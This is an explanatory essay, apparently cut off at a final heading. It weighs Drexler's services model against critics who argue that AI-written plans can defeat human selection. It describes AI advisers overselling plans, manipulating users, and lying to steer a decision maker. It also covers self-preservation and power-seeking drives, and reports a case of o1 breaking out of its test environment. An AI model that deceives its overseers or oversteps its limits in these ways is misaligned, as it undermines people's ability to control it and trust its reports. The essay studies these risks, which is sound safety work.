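# Does choosing among AI-made plans keep people in control? Drexler's services model and the argument that the plan itself is dangerous

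## What do the two sides disagree about?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have argued since at least 2012 about a safeguard in which an AI system writes a plan and a person decides whether to carry it out. Supporters think this keeps people in control of events even when the system plans far better than any person. Critics think it gives little protection, because someone who cannot foresee what a plan will do has not really decided what happens. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for the safeguard while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Its best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013.

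A *plan* is a written sequence of actions for bringing about a stated result. A *proposer* is an AI system that produces plans on request. In *selection*, a person chooses one of the proposed plans or rejects them all. The *capability gap* is how much better the proposer is than the person choosing at foreseeing what a plan will do. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions or gives advice, so a proposer is one kind of oracle. A *unitary agent* is a single AI system that forms goals, makes plans and carries them out itself. Most early writing about dangerous AI was about unitary agents, and the safeguard in effect gives the last of those steps, carrying out the plans, to people instead.

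Suppose a government wants to double its country's electricity supply in ten years. It asks AI planning services for proposals and receives five plans. The first builds a fleet of identical nuclear reactors. The second covers the dry south with solar panels and batteries and runs new transmission lines north. The third builds gas plants quickly and replaces them later, and the fourth relies on offshore wind and on cables to neighbouring countries. The fifth mixes all of these and has new control software run the grid hour by hour, which makes it the cheapest. Each plan comes with a budget, a timetable and a summary of risks. The energy minister and her advisers study them for a month and pick the fifth. Both sides of the dispute would agree that she made a choice, but they would disagree about how much of what follows it determined.

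### From "tool AI" to AI services

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) set off the first big round of the argument. Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, at the time, and he was explaining why it would not recommend donations to the institute. As he understood it, the institute believed that a vastly intelligent machine would pursue some goal with overwhelming power, so its builders had to get the goal right beforehand. Karnofsky objected that this assumed the machine would be an agent.

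Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two short programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An "agent" then executes A, while a "tool" summarises the calculation for the user by describing A, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that also score well on P. Programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software.

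He distinguished tools from oracles, using "oracle" more narrowly than the definition above. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents built to want to answer helpfully. He argued that a tool wants nothing, so there is no reason to expect trickery when it displays its results. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, which leaves open whether it has goals.

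Karnofsky also anticipated some replies. To the reply that gathering data is itself a risky action, he answered that the tool can treat its data as fixed and explain what more it would need. To the reply that people will build agents anyway to outrun their rivals, he answered that people that reckless would not stop to use the institute's safety theory either. The second answer is a reason to doubt the institute's programme, but it doesn't show that the pressure to build agents is any weaker.

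Yudkowsky replied the same year. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* (Grace, 2014), a set of reading-group notes, summarizes his central point: a tool AI that avoids catastrophe does not seem easy to specify formally. If the programmers score the system's output by how good the end result is, and give no weight to how accurately the user understands the prediction, the best-scoring output may be a falsehood that leads the user to bring that result about. Yudkowsky also doubted that Google Maps was a good guide to much more complex systems. The program that won the $1 million Netflix Prize blended 107 algorithms, and a person would find it far harder than with Google Maps to work out why it gave a particular answer.

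Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the oracle paper, made the objection that bears most directly on selection. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, imagines asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. It returns two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases, and people pick the second. The choice is easy because each plan is labelled with its outcome. An efficient real plan would read more like a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, so people would be choosing among summaries. Safety would then depend on the rule for what counts as a good summary, as it depended before on the agent's goal. People can't choose that rule by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what plans the samples describe. They can train the system on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought better than nothing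 but not much of a security measure.

A reader commented under the post that Armstrong had assumed an opaque system, while Karnofsky had in mind a transparent one whose chain of inference people could inspect. The objection is fair and identifies a real difference between them. Karnofsky's argument relies heavily on people being able to follow the reasoning behind a plan, and Armstrong's is much weaker if they can.

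The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted these ideas into four types of system, which Grace (2014) lists in *Superintelligence 15*: the oracle, which answers questions; the genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next; the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives; and the tool. Bostrom held that each type could more or less do the work of the others, so they differ in their approach to control but hardly at all in what they can ultimately achieve. Grace reads him as arguing that a tool's search process, if strong enough, is more or less a goal. This argument moved attention from what a system does with a finished plan to how it found the plan. Grace was not fully convinced, because a system that describes the consequences of a plan its user already has in mind also searches a large space of possible outputs, but it selects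 them for accuracy without regard to their effect on the world.

In January 2019, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) extended the argument from the single program Karnofsky had described to a whole economy of them. In Drexler's *services model*, also called Comprehensive AI Services, advanced AI consists of many systems that each perform bounded tasks, and planning is one of the services. Some of these services are agents. In a talk in London the year before, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed towards goals, plans in some way and interacts with the world. A self-driving car qualifies by that standard. His example of a system that is not an agent was a translator that knows history, chemistry and human motives better than any person, but is still a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and gives out another. He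 expected the highest level of planning to be done by systems that give options to the people in charge, who would not want to give up their power.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, saw Drexler's thesis as more or less a combination of the tool AI debate and the economist Robin Hanson's expectation that there will be many AI systems rather than one. People he sent the review to objected, many of them with the old replies to Karnofsky.

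In March 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published a third position, describing a slower failure in which AI serves people's measurable targets better than the things they care about. Alexander gives the example of a website, where maximising clicks is an objective task but giving visitors something of real value is a vague one. In late 2021 MIRI published written conversations in which Yudkowsky, arguing with Christiano and others, maintained that the danger is already present in the search for a sufficiently powerful plan.

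### What each side would ask the minister

Drexler would ask whether the five plans came from separate services or from one system under five headings. He would ask whether they show real trade-offs between cost, reliability and land, so that her preferences can affect the choice, and whether a *critic*, an AI system whose task is to find and explain faults in plans, reviewed each one. He would also ask whether the government can change course in year three, since he points out that adopting a long-term strategy need not mean a long-term commitment. He is less concerned about how she chooses. Under time pressure, he writes, a decision maker could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and go with a gut feeling.

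Yudkowsky would object to the word "presumably". An enormous number of energy plans are possible, and some process reduced them to five before the minister saw any. He would ask what that process favoured, and whether anyone in the ministry could find a step in the fifth plan, say in the specification of the control software, that would do great harm in year eight. If nobody could, the minister's preference for cheap plans over expensive ones has no bearing on whether the country is safe.

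Christiano would ask what the government intends to measure. It can easily measure how much electricity is delivered and at what price, but it is harder to measure whether its own engineers still understand the grid in year nine. A plan can do very well on delivery and price while the engineers lose that understanding.

### Goals, harm and detection

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three questions: whether the AI proposing the plans has goals of its own, whether its plans would do harm if people carried them out, and whether the person choosing can tell if a plan would do harm. Writers on both sides have often answered one of these questions and thought they had answered another.

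An AI system without goals can still propose a harmful plan. Karnofsky himself accepts that a tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first. If the electricity planners score plans by supply and cost but leave out the effect on the rivers that cool the power stations, the top-ranked plan may run a river dry, even though no system was trying to harm it.

Conversely, a *misaligned* proposer, one aimed at something other than what its users want, can give a harmless answer that people can use. Bostrom accepts that such an oracle might still be useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen recounts one of his reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*: some problems have answers that are easy to check, however hard they were to find. An engineer can verify that proposed power lines stay within their load limits without trusting whoever designed them, but most ten-year national strategies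 can't be checked so easily.

People may also be unable to detect a fault in a plan made by a well-intentioned system. Grace considers a genie that sincerely tries to do what its user wants and describes its intended actions beforehand, but has misunderstood human values in a subtle way that will ruin the outcome. The genie cannot describe the whole future in a short conversation, so it must summarise. To warn the user, it would have to mention the one detail that matters, but it does not know that this detail matters because that is what it has misunderstood. The preview helps only when the system knows that some feature might bother people but is unsure whether it would.

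Sometimes the person choosing knows a plan is dangerous and picks it anyway, and giving people the choice doesn't protect against this. Bostrom notes that people could misuse an oracle that works exactly as its makers intended, and Drexler said in his talk that the use of AI by bad actors was what scared him.

In the 2012 exchange, Karnofsky argued that a tool has no wants and concluded that it would be far safer than an agent. Without wants, a tool would have one less reason to deceive people, but its plans could still be bad and people might not notice.

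Armstrong's argument also has a gap, because it holds only if plans are scored partly on how people will react to them. He concluded that even a system with no objectives except those people give it would be driven to trick and seduce its users. He reasoned that a plan people would abandon halfway does not achieve its goal, so a search for plans that achieve their goals will favour those that people never want to stop, or cannot stop in time. Grace describes a search that ignores people's reactions, using the field's stock example of a system told to produce paperclips. The system looks for something its user could *do* that would yield many paperclips, not for something it could *say* to that end. A plan that sounds appalling can then still score well, and nothing in the search favours disguise. Even so, the user may fail to notice the perverse way in which the instructions would work out.

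### What both sides accept

Both sides accept that advice can do harm through the people who follow it. Drexler repeats Bostrom's warning that a question-answering system could recruit people as unwitting tools, and he considers it hazardous to combine the abilities to model the world, form plans and communicate with people. He predicts great demand for systems that have all three. He also writes that effective human oversight is not enough to avoid enormous problems, because systems that provide what people think they want can still do damage. He accepts Bostrom's case that nobody could safely give broad goals to a self-improving general agent, and adds that a society with comprehensive AI services would have the means to build one.

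The critics also concede something, though less. Armstrong rated the tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much", and thought a list full of terrible plans would be very useful information because the builders could correct the system and ask again.

The two sides disagree only partly about speed. Grace notes that if people are slow and scarce compared with AI systems, there may be strong pressure to automate every decision. Drexler agrees where seconds count, as in missile defence and financial trading, but he denies it for strategy, where the stakes are higher and there is time to deliberate. The electricity decision is of the second kind, since the minister has a month, a staff and no rival who gains if she uses the whole month. If choosing among the five plans fails to protect her country, the reason would have to be what the plans contain and how much of it she and her advisers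 can see, not haste.

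## How is human choice meant to keep the direction human?

Drexler proposes organising very capable AI much as a government or large firm organises its staff. Some groups draw up plans, others criticise them or carry them out, and the people in charge make the decisions that come between these steps. Drexler worked this out in sections 26 to 28 of the 2019 report. He named it *open agency* in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) and restated it around the turn of 2026 in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of essays in his newsletter AI Prospects.

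The arrangement hardly changed over those years, but the technology Drexler had in mind did. In 2019 he expected many specialised programs. By 2023 he could point to large language models, which give varied outputs to a prompt, and people discard most of those outputs. He thinks planning should work the same way, with someone asking for plans, getting many and discarding most of them.

### From a goal to a revised plan

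The process starts when a person states a goal. In an open agency, that goal is a prompt that its writer can replace, whereas a unitary agent holds its goal internally and may defend it against change. Drexler's most detailed account of this stage concerns engineering design. A conversational system discusses with the client what to build, using sketches and references to earlier designs as well as words. A second layer turns the result into technical specifications, and the client refines the objectives and constraints along the way. The energy minister would use this stage to add a budget, a tolerable number of blackouts and a list of places where nobody may build to the goal "double the supply".

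Proposers then generate candidate plans. In the engineering version, the system drafts a design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and tries again. Some constraints are unwritten because everyone takes them for granted. To supply these, Drexler relies on models that predict what people approve and disapprove of. Such a model would add the features people expect and drop options with side effects they would predictably reject. Critics compare the remaining plans, explain the trade-offs, and tell users and regulators how each plan could fail. Drexler wants the critics to be diverse and independent, which he thinks would make it easy to stop them colluding with the proposers.

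People then choose among the plans. Each plan has a written description, because the systems that will carry it out need one. Drexler adds, "with caveats", that people may be able to interpret the description too, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He does not ask them to understand how the AI arrived at the plan. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he wrote that interpretability is important for proposals but less important for the processes that develop them. Karnofsky had asked for more, since his "tool" gives the user a summary of the calculation itself. Asking for less makes Drexler's scheme easier to build, but the scheme then depends more on the text of the plan, which Armstrong thought people would be unable to judge.

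Separate systems then carry out the steps, each with a schedule, a budget and a defined authority. Other systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan based on what they learn. Drexler holds that the problem of an AI resisting correction does not arise when plans include provisions for their own revision.

A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page objected that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The objection seems right but limited. Drexler gives good reasons why a planning model would not defend last year's plan. But a minister who wants to abandon the fifth plan in year three will still face contractors, half-built power lines and a ministry that has staked its reputation on finishing.

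Drexler's best example is cancer research. An early draft of *The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, described how a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer might steal resources, spread robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that it is difficult to imagine developers treating cancer research as a single task for a single system. Developing even one new therapy requires separate skills in forming concepts, running experiments and analysing data, as well as allocating money and managing the project. AI could automate all of this while the law still required people to oversee clinical use and experiments on living subjects. It could also describe each research proposal by its likely consequences for people, and direct the overseers' limited attention to the parts they would care about. This oversight addresses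 the worry about kidnapping, since no ethics board would approve it, but it does less about harms that a board fails to notice in a trial design it approves.

### Excellent decisions and excellent options

All of this would matter little if keeping people in charge meant accepting much worse decisions. Drexler argues in Section 27 of the report that it does not: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." To decide well, a system has to find good courses of action and estimate what each would lead to, and suggesting good options takes the same work. So anyone who owns a system good enough to make the decision can, with little extra work, use it to advise on the decision instead.

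Letting the system decide might still save time and lead to a better final choice. Drexler thinks both gains are large for tactical decisions and small for strategic ones, which leave time to think. The criteria for a strategy are also often ambiguous, and the right choice depends partly on what people want. He argues that as decisions get bigger, handing them over carries more risk and brings less benefit.

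People can also choose a strategy slowly and still act on it quickly. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. He thinks events will rarely require leaders to rethink a whole strategy at superhuman speed, especially if they have had excellent advice beforehand. An approved strategy can allow for great flexibility in an emergency.

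The argument shows that people can keep the final choice without giving up much, but it gives no reason to think that their choice will catch an error all the options share. A system that makes excellent decisions by some standard can offer options that are excellent by that same standard. If the standard leaves out the rivers that cool the power stations, every plan the system offers may leave them out too.

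Drexler suggests that the system compare plans using Pareto criteria. Plan A *dominates* plan B if A is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The system can drop the dominated plans and present the others with their costs, benefits and risks. He does not want it to rank plans with a single utility function, a formula that turns every outcome into one score, because people's preferences may not fit any known or consistent formula. To use such a function, someone would have to settle in advance how many blackouts are worth a billion euros.

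Suppose the gas plan costs 300 billion euros, takes six years and leaves homes without power for two hours a year. The wind plan costs 350 billion, takes nine years and leaves them without power for three. Gas dominates wind because it is better on all three criteria, so the minister would never see the wind plan. This does her no harm if cost, delay and blackouts are all she cares about, because her favourite of the generated plans will survive the filter whatever positive weight she gives to each. But if carbon emissions are added as a fourth criterion, wind is no longer worse on everything, and she would see it. The method spares people from stating how they would trade one good against another. They still have to know which goods and harms to include, and the filter can remove the wrong plans if its forecasts are wrong.

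### Limits on tasks but not on ability

Drexler expects systems with bounded tasks to have no reason to seek power. The usual argument against this is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that many different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. He accepts the thesis under its own conditions, but points out in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) that Bostrom stated it for systems that act on final goals, which by definition are long-term. A system ordered to finish a substation by March, within a fixed budget, has little use for power it could exercise after the deadline.

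Drexler also argues that when a system works under a budget, better optimisation means using fewer resources. And developers keep the components that perform best at their tasks, so they are less likely to keep one that spends effort on something else. Animals evolved to preserve themselves because those that didn't left no descendants, but AI training does not ordinarily score a model on its own survival. Drexler grants that models can learn self-preserving behaviour from human writing and show it in some contexts, but he thinks developers can change a learned pattern more easily than a basic drive.

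The budget argument depends on what the budget counts. A system with a deadline may improve its chances by using computing time that isn't counted, or by getting around a restriction that slows it down. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a small example in which OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This need not count as a bid for power, and Drexler includes such behaviour among the real risks that engineers still have to solve. But the model overstepped its authority even though the task was bounded, so people need a way to enforce limits as well as state them.

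Drexler also accepts that something like power-seeking can appear in a whole system of services even when no component has power as a goal. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light. A planning service that governments like will gain customers, data and computing power whether or not any part has those as goals.

Drexler doesn't require the components in this scheme to be narrow or weak. As he puts it in the 2023 essay, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Proposer, critic and monitor are roles, and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. The scheme limits what a system may do and spend, but not how much it knows or how skilled it is. He has good reason to insist on this, because an arrangement that worked only with weak components couldn't do the hardest jobs, and people who wanted those jobs done would look elsewhere.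 In the 2026 restatement he writes that smarter systems improve performance in every role.

The drawback is that this arrangement sets no limit on how much more capable the proposer can be than the minister. The proposer may know far more than the minister about electricity grids and about how ministers think. Safety then has to come from the critics, the limits on each task, the monitoring and the minister's own choice, because the proposer can't be assumed to be too weak to do harm.

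### Where Drexler expects trouble

Drexler says the arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that it leaves some failures unaddressed. His main worry is that AI will evolve towards pleasing people, with catastrophic results for their judgement, abilities and values. He compares this with social media, where algorithms have produced addiction and polarisation by maximising engagement, as their makers selected them to do.

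The same concern leads him to warn in the 2019 report that human oversight is not enough. Bad actors might build seductive systems on purpose, and competition for market share might produce them unintentionally. He compares these systems to news that spreads whether or not it is true and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy. He argues that if developers measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will often be harmful too.

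Drexler expects competition to leave the final choice in strategic decisions with people, but he also expects it to favour advisers that manipulate people's choices unless something counteracts it. Both could happen at once. The minister would still make the decision, but she would be choosing among plans from whichever planning service ministers most enjoyed using.

### Does competition push people to give up the choice?

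Drexler calls the arguments that competition and security will force people to give up strategic control "surprisingly weak". Branwen makes the best-known case for such pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that systems that act on their own will be more intelligent than systems that only advise and will outcompete them in the market.

The market argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double their speed. Removing a human step that takes a fraction *h* of the total time multiplies the speed by 1/(1 − *h*).

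This formula puts rough numbers on Drexler's split between tactics and strategy. The minister takes one month to choose a plan that takes ten years to build, so *h* is 1/121 and cutting her out would speed things up by less than 1 per cent. If AI shortened the building work to ten months, cutting her out would speed things up by 10 per cent, and if the work took only one month, the whole process would go twice as fast without her. Drexler expects AI to accelerate every stage of design, production and deployment. If he is right, some decisions that now allow plenty of time will become more like the ones he would hand over. This matters only where a rival gains by finishing first, which could easily be true for a general but is not for the minister.

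Most of Branwen's examples, such as trading and armed drones, are tactical, so Drexler can accept them. In the drone example, an air force struggles to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and operational pressure slowly leads the overseers to approve decisions without scrutiny. His chess example is more interesting because it involves people choosing among AI proposals. In "advanced chess", human players use chess programs during the game, and around the early 2000s they contributed a good deal by picking among the moves their programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing opening moves before the game.

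Chess has a fixed objective, though. Every player wants to win, so the human adds no information about what winning is worth. The minister's choice does add this kind of information, because how much land to give up for cheaper power depends on what people in her country want. The chess result should worry Drexler most where strategy comes close to a contest with one objective, as in a war for survival. It also fits his account in one respect, since people kept doing the slow preparation.

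On intelligence, Branwen argues that a system learns better when it can choose its own data, experiments and computing time. He adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool by declining to act, assuming it can learn when acting doesn't help. This is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's proposal than to Drexler's, because a proposer in the services model could run its own experiments and still give the finished plans to a minister. Branwen also concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents. These obstacles are probably strongest in national strategy, so Branwen and Drexler are closer on that question than they first appear.

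Evidence from 2026 comes mainly from programming. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study by the AI company Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve every action. The study found that experienced users increasingly let it run without manual approval. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, though some users may have been adjusting the product to their taste. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the top users let it work for more than forty minutes at a stretch, while experienced users also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. In a later report covering about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store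 and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

These users are giving up approval of each step and relying more on monitoring, but they still decide what to build, which is roughly the division Drexler recommends. Anthropic also concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. However, this evidence only weakly supports his claim about strategy, because a government can't test and undo ten years of construction the way a programmer usually can with an agent's work.

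People also delegate for more reasons than Drexler considers. He asks whether rivals will force leaders to hand over decisions. But a programmer who switches off approvals may only be tired of giving them, and Yudkowsky and Soares write in the supplement to their book that AI companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep their authority also depends on the absence of high confidence that AI will consistently choose in line with human preferences. Claude Code's users seem to gain confidence through ordinary use, and a ministry might do the same after several good plans, whether or not the next plan deserved that confidence.

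Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, writes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler is mapping what people could build, not quite predicting what they will build. He also says that Drexler writes little about when people would want agents anyway. Drexler similarly describes the burden of proof in terms of what is possible. He says that his opponents must show that dangerous agency emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he must show only that some designs stay steerable. That may be enough to refute the claim that dangerous agency is inevitable, but it leaves open whether people under pressure will choose the steerable designs.

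People might also give up control through the choice itself. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking an AI for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be uniquely effective, so the best plan could well be to put it to work as an agent. The minister's fifth plan, with its grid-control software, is a mild version of this. If she chooses that plan, she hands over the running of the grid, however long she deliberated first. Drexler would want the software to have a bounded task and a monitor, and the government to be able to replace it. The minister would need to check that the plan provides all three and that its limits on the software would hold in practice.

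## Can an adviser have no stake in being believed?

Drexler expects competition to favour planning services that manipulate the people who use them. In section 25 of the 2019 report, he argues that developers can remove one cause of this by scoring a system on the results its advice would produce if the client followed it, rather than on the results it actually produces. He thinks scoring actual results encourages manipulation and the alternative is neutral. He doesn't claim that the point is new.

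Even a system that wants nothing has a stake in being believed, in this sense, if more persuasive advice gets a higher score. Training or search will then tend to make its advice more persuasive.

### Two scores for the same plan

Suppose a client accepts a plan with probability *p*, and let *b* be the baseline, meaning the value of what happens if the client rejects it. The score on results is then

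*p* × E[value | accepted] + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where E[value | accepted] is the expected value of the outcome given that the client accepts. The conditional score is E[value | accepted] alone, so *p* drops out.

Suppose a plan for the grid is worth 10 and the baseline is 0. If the planning service describes it plainly, the minister accepts it 30 per cent of the time, and the service's expected score on results is 3. If the service oversells it, she accepts it 90 per cent of the time, and the expected score is 9. The conditional score, which assumes she accepts the plan, is 10 either way.

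The first rule rewards a system for persuading the minister whenever its plan beats the baseline by the developers' own measure. If that measure captured everything she cares about, overselling would at least push her towards a better outcome. But if it leaves out the rivers that cool the power stations, the system is rewarded for talking her into a plan that runs one dry. Drexler expects such a system, at a minimum, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2012 that a search for successful plans will favour plans that trick their users. His argument assumes the first rule, and Drexler's second rule directly answers it.

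### What indifference leaves open

The conditional score neither rewards nor penalises overselling. The two descriptions tie at 10, so any small extra influence can decide between them. Suppose the developers also add a tenth of *p* to the score because they like satisfied customers. The plain description then scores 10.03 and the oversold one 10.09. User ratings or contract renewals could easily have an effect that large.

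The rule also treats acceptance as a single event, which it rarely is with a ten-year plan. Suppose the plan is worth 10 if the government finishes it and 2 if the government gives up in year three. After a plain description, the government finishes 60 per cent of the time, and the conditional score is 6.8. After a description that oversells the plan, ministers are more committed and finish 95 per cent of the time, for a score of 9.6. Persuasion again raises the score, because the rule assumes only that the government accepts the plan at the start. Developers could count only the cases in which the government finishes, but then a plan that failed whenever anyone revised it would score no worse for that, and Drexler wants plans that people can revise.

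A subtler problem is that the rule relies on Drexler's claim that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, is independent of the probability of the action. This claim can fail when people's reasons for accepting a plan are related to how things would have gone anyway. Suppose the economy is equally likely to boom or slump, and the next decade is worth 10 in a boom and 0 in a slump. A useless showpiece that ministers accept only in booms gets a conditional score of 10. A plan that they always accept and that adds 2 in either case is worth 12 or 2, so it scores 7 and the rule ranks it below the showpiece.

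Developers can fix this by scoring each plan on the difference it makes in the same circumstances, which gives the showpiece 0 and the useful plan 2. But nobody observes how the decade would have gone without the plan, so a model has to estimate that.

Even the repaired rule concerns only how a system presents a plan. Drexler acknowledges this in a parenthesis, where he says that avoiding options that achieve a stated objective in some perverse way depends on "the quality of the options and their assessment".

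### Only the chosen plan gets tested

Another problem with scoring plans by their real outcomes is that developers see only the outcome of the plan the minister chose. Researchers have studied this problem in forecasting. A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards a forecaster for accuracy, and it is *proper* if an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

The minister might have two plans, with true chances of success of 60 and 10 per cent. She builds whichever one the forecaster rates higher, and the forecaster's penalty is the squared error of its forecast for that plan. If the forecaster is honest, she builds the first and the expected penalty is 0.24. If it gives the first plan a 5 per cent chance and the second its true 10 per cent, she builds the second and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The forecaster isn't penalised for lying about the first plan, because that plan is never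 built. It has no interest in what happens to the grid, yet it does better by steering the minister to the worse plan, whose failure is easier to predict. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's general result from 2010 that no scoring rule treating the options symmetrically guarantees honesty when the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

The known fix is for the decision maker to choose partly at random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) divides the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. In the overselling example, the system would get 33.3 when the minister accepts the plainly described plan and 11.1 when she accepts the oversold one, so it averages 10 either way. If she follows the two forecasts nine times in ten and builds the other plan once in ten, the lie raises the expected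 penalty from 0.33 to about 0.63. A website can choose page layouts this way, but no government would build a national grid it expects to fail to keep its forecasters honest.

Some researchers accept that the adviser has a stake and correct for it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed payments to keep an expert honest even when the expert cares which decision follows. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, change the approval rule instead. Their adviser reports a plan's chance of success, is penalised for inaccuracy and gains if the plan is approved. Suppose the minister wants every plan with at least a 50 per cent chance, the penalty is the square of the exaggeration, and approval is worth 0.04 on the same scale. The adviser will then exaggerate by up to 20 percentage points, because 0.2² = 0.04. If the minister requires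 a reported chance of at least 70 per cent, she will approve exactly the plans whose true chance is at least 50 per cent.

This shows that an adviser with a stake can still be useful, but the minister has to know how much approval is worth to the adviser compared with accuracy. If it is worth more than 0.25 here, the adviser can gain by reporting a chance of 100 per cent even for a plan that deserves rejection, and no bar separates the good plans from the bad. I know of no such figure for a language model. The mathematical model also applies its penalty for inaccuracy whether or not the plan goes ahead.

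### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove the stake with almost the opposite condition. Drexler counts only the cases in which the client follows the advice, while their *counterfactual oracle* gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the operators' equipment hides an answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets zero and shuts down before people see what it wrote. The reward is

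*I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *F* is the quantity to predict, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the equipment hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the answer.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if its prediction stayed hidden. If investors saw the prediction, the company earned 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, as intended. A system scored on public outcomes could have settled on a prediction of 10.5 for that company, which would have come true once investors saw it.

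The design has one clear advantage over Drexler's rule. Chance decides whether an answer counts, so the answer's wording can't affect whether it counts, and the boom-and-slump problem doesn't arise. The design can also be simpler than it first seemed. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) answered a question from Christiano by showing that a plain sequence predictor could serve the same purpose without a reward function.

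But the design suits forecasts much better than plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. For the minister, this would mean building a plan whose assessment nobody had read. They also describe a design in which the oracle can only pick from a list of answers already known to be safe. To choose among research projects, for example, a funder could back the oracle's pick along with a random one and reward the oracle based on the difference in their results. That comes close to scoring the difference a plan makes, but the funder has to pay for two projects. It might work for pilot projects in the electricity plan, though not for the whole grid.

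Some people doubt that such an oracle can be built. A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* asks how anyone would secure the automatic scoring system against a superintelligence. The essay *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that doesn't consider the effects of its own answers would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it. Systems that produce answers in different ways can all score well in training, so even a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee this kind of oracle.

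### What training on approval rewards

Developers train chat systems partly on human approval. People compare answers, or a model predicts which they would prefer, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the notation above, the score is *p* itself. The oversold grid plan gets 0.9 and the plain one 0.3, whether the plan is worth 10 or −10. This training fails Drexler's condition more completely than scoring on results, which depends partly on the plan's value. It can also make wrong answers more convincing.

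Drexler can reply that approval is only one of the things developers might measure. When they train a system to write code, they can run every program against a set of tests, which it can pass whether or not anyone likes it. His engineering design process also scores candidates in simulation. If the simulation assumes that people carry out the plan, their willingness to accept it doesn't affect the score. The simulation tests all five electricity plans against the same booms and slumps. I think this is the best version of his proposal. It depends entirely on the simulation, as he said it would.

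Approval can still influence both the choice of plans and the text that explains them. Drexler would use approval models to filter plans, and a search that uses such a model may find plans that merely look acceptable. Much depends on whether the model predicts people's reaction to the plan's full consequences or to the text they will read. The text could be affected even if a planning service scores plans in a careful simulation, because the service could then have a chatbot trained on approval explain them to the minister.

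### How persuasive AI is now

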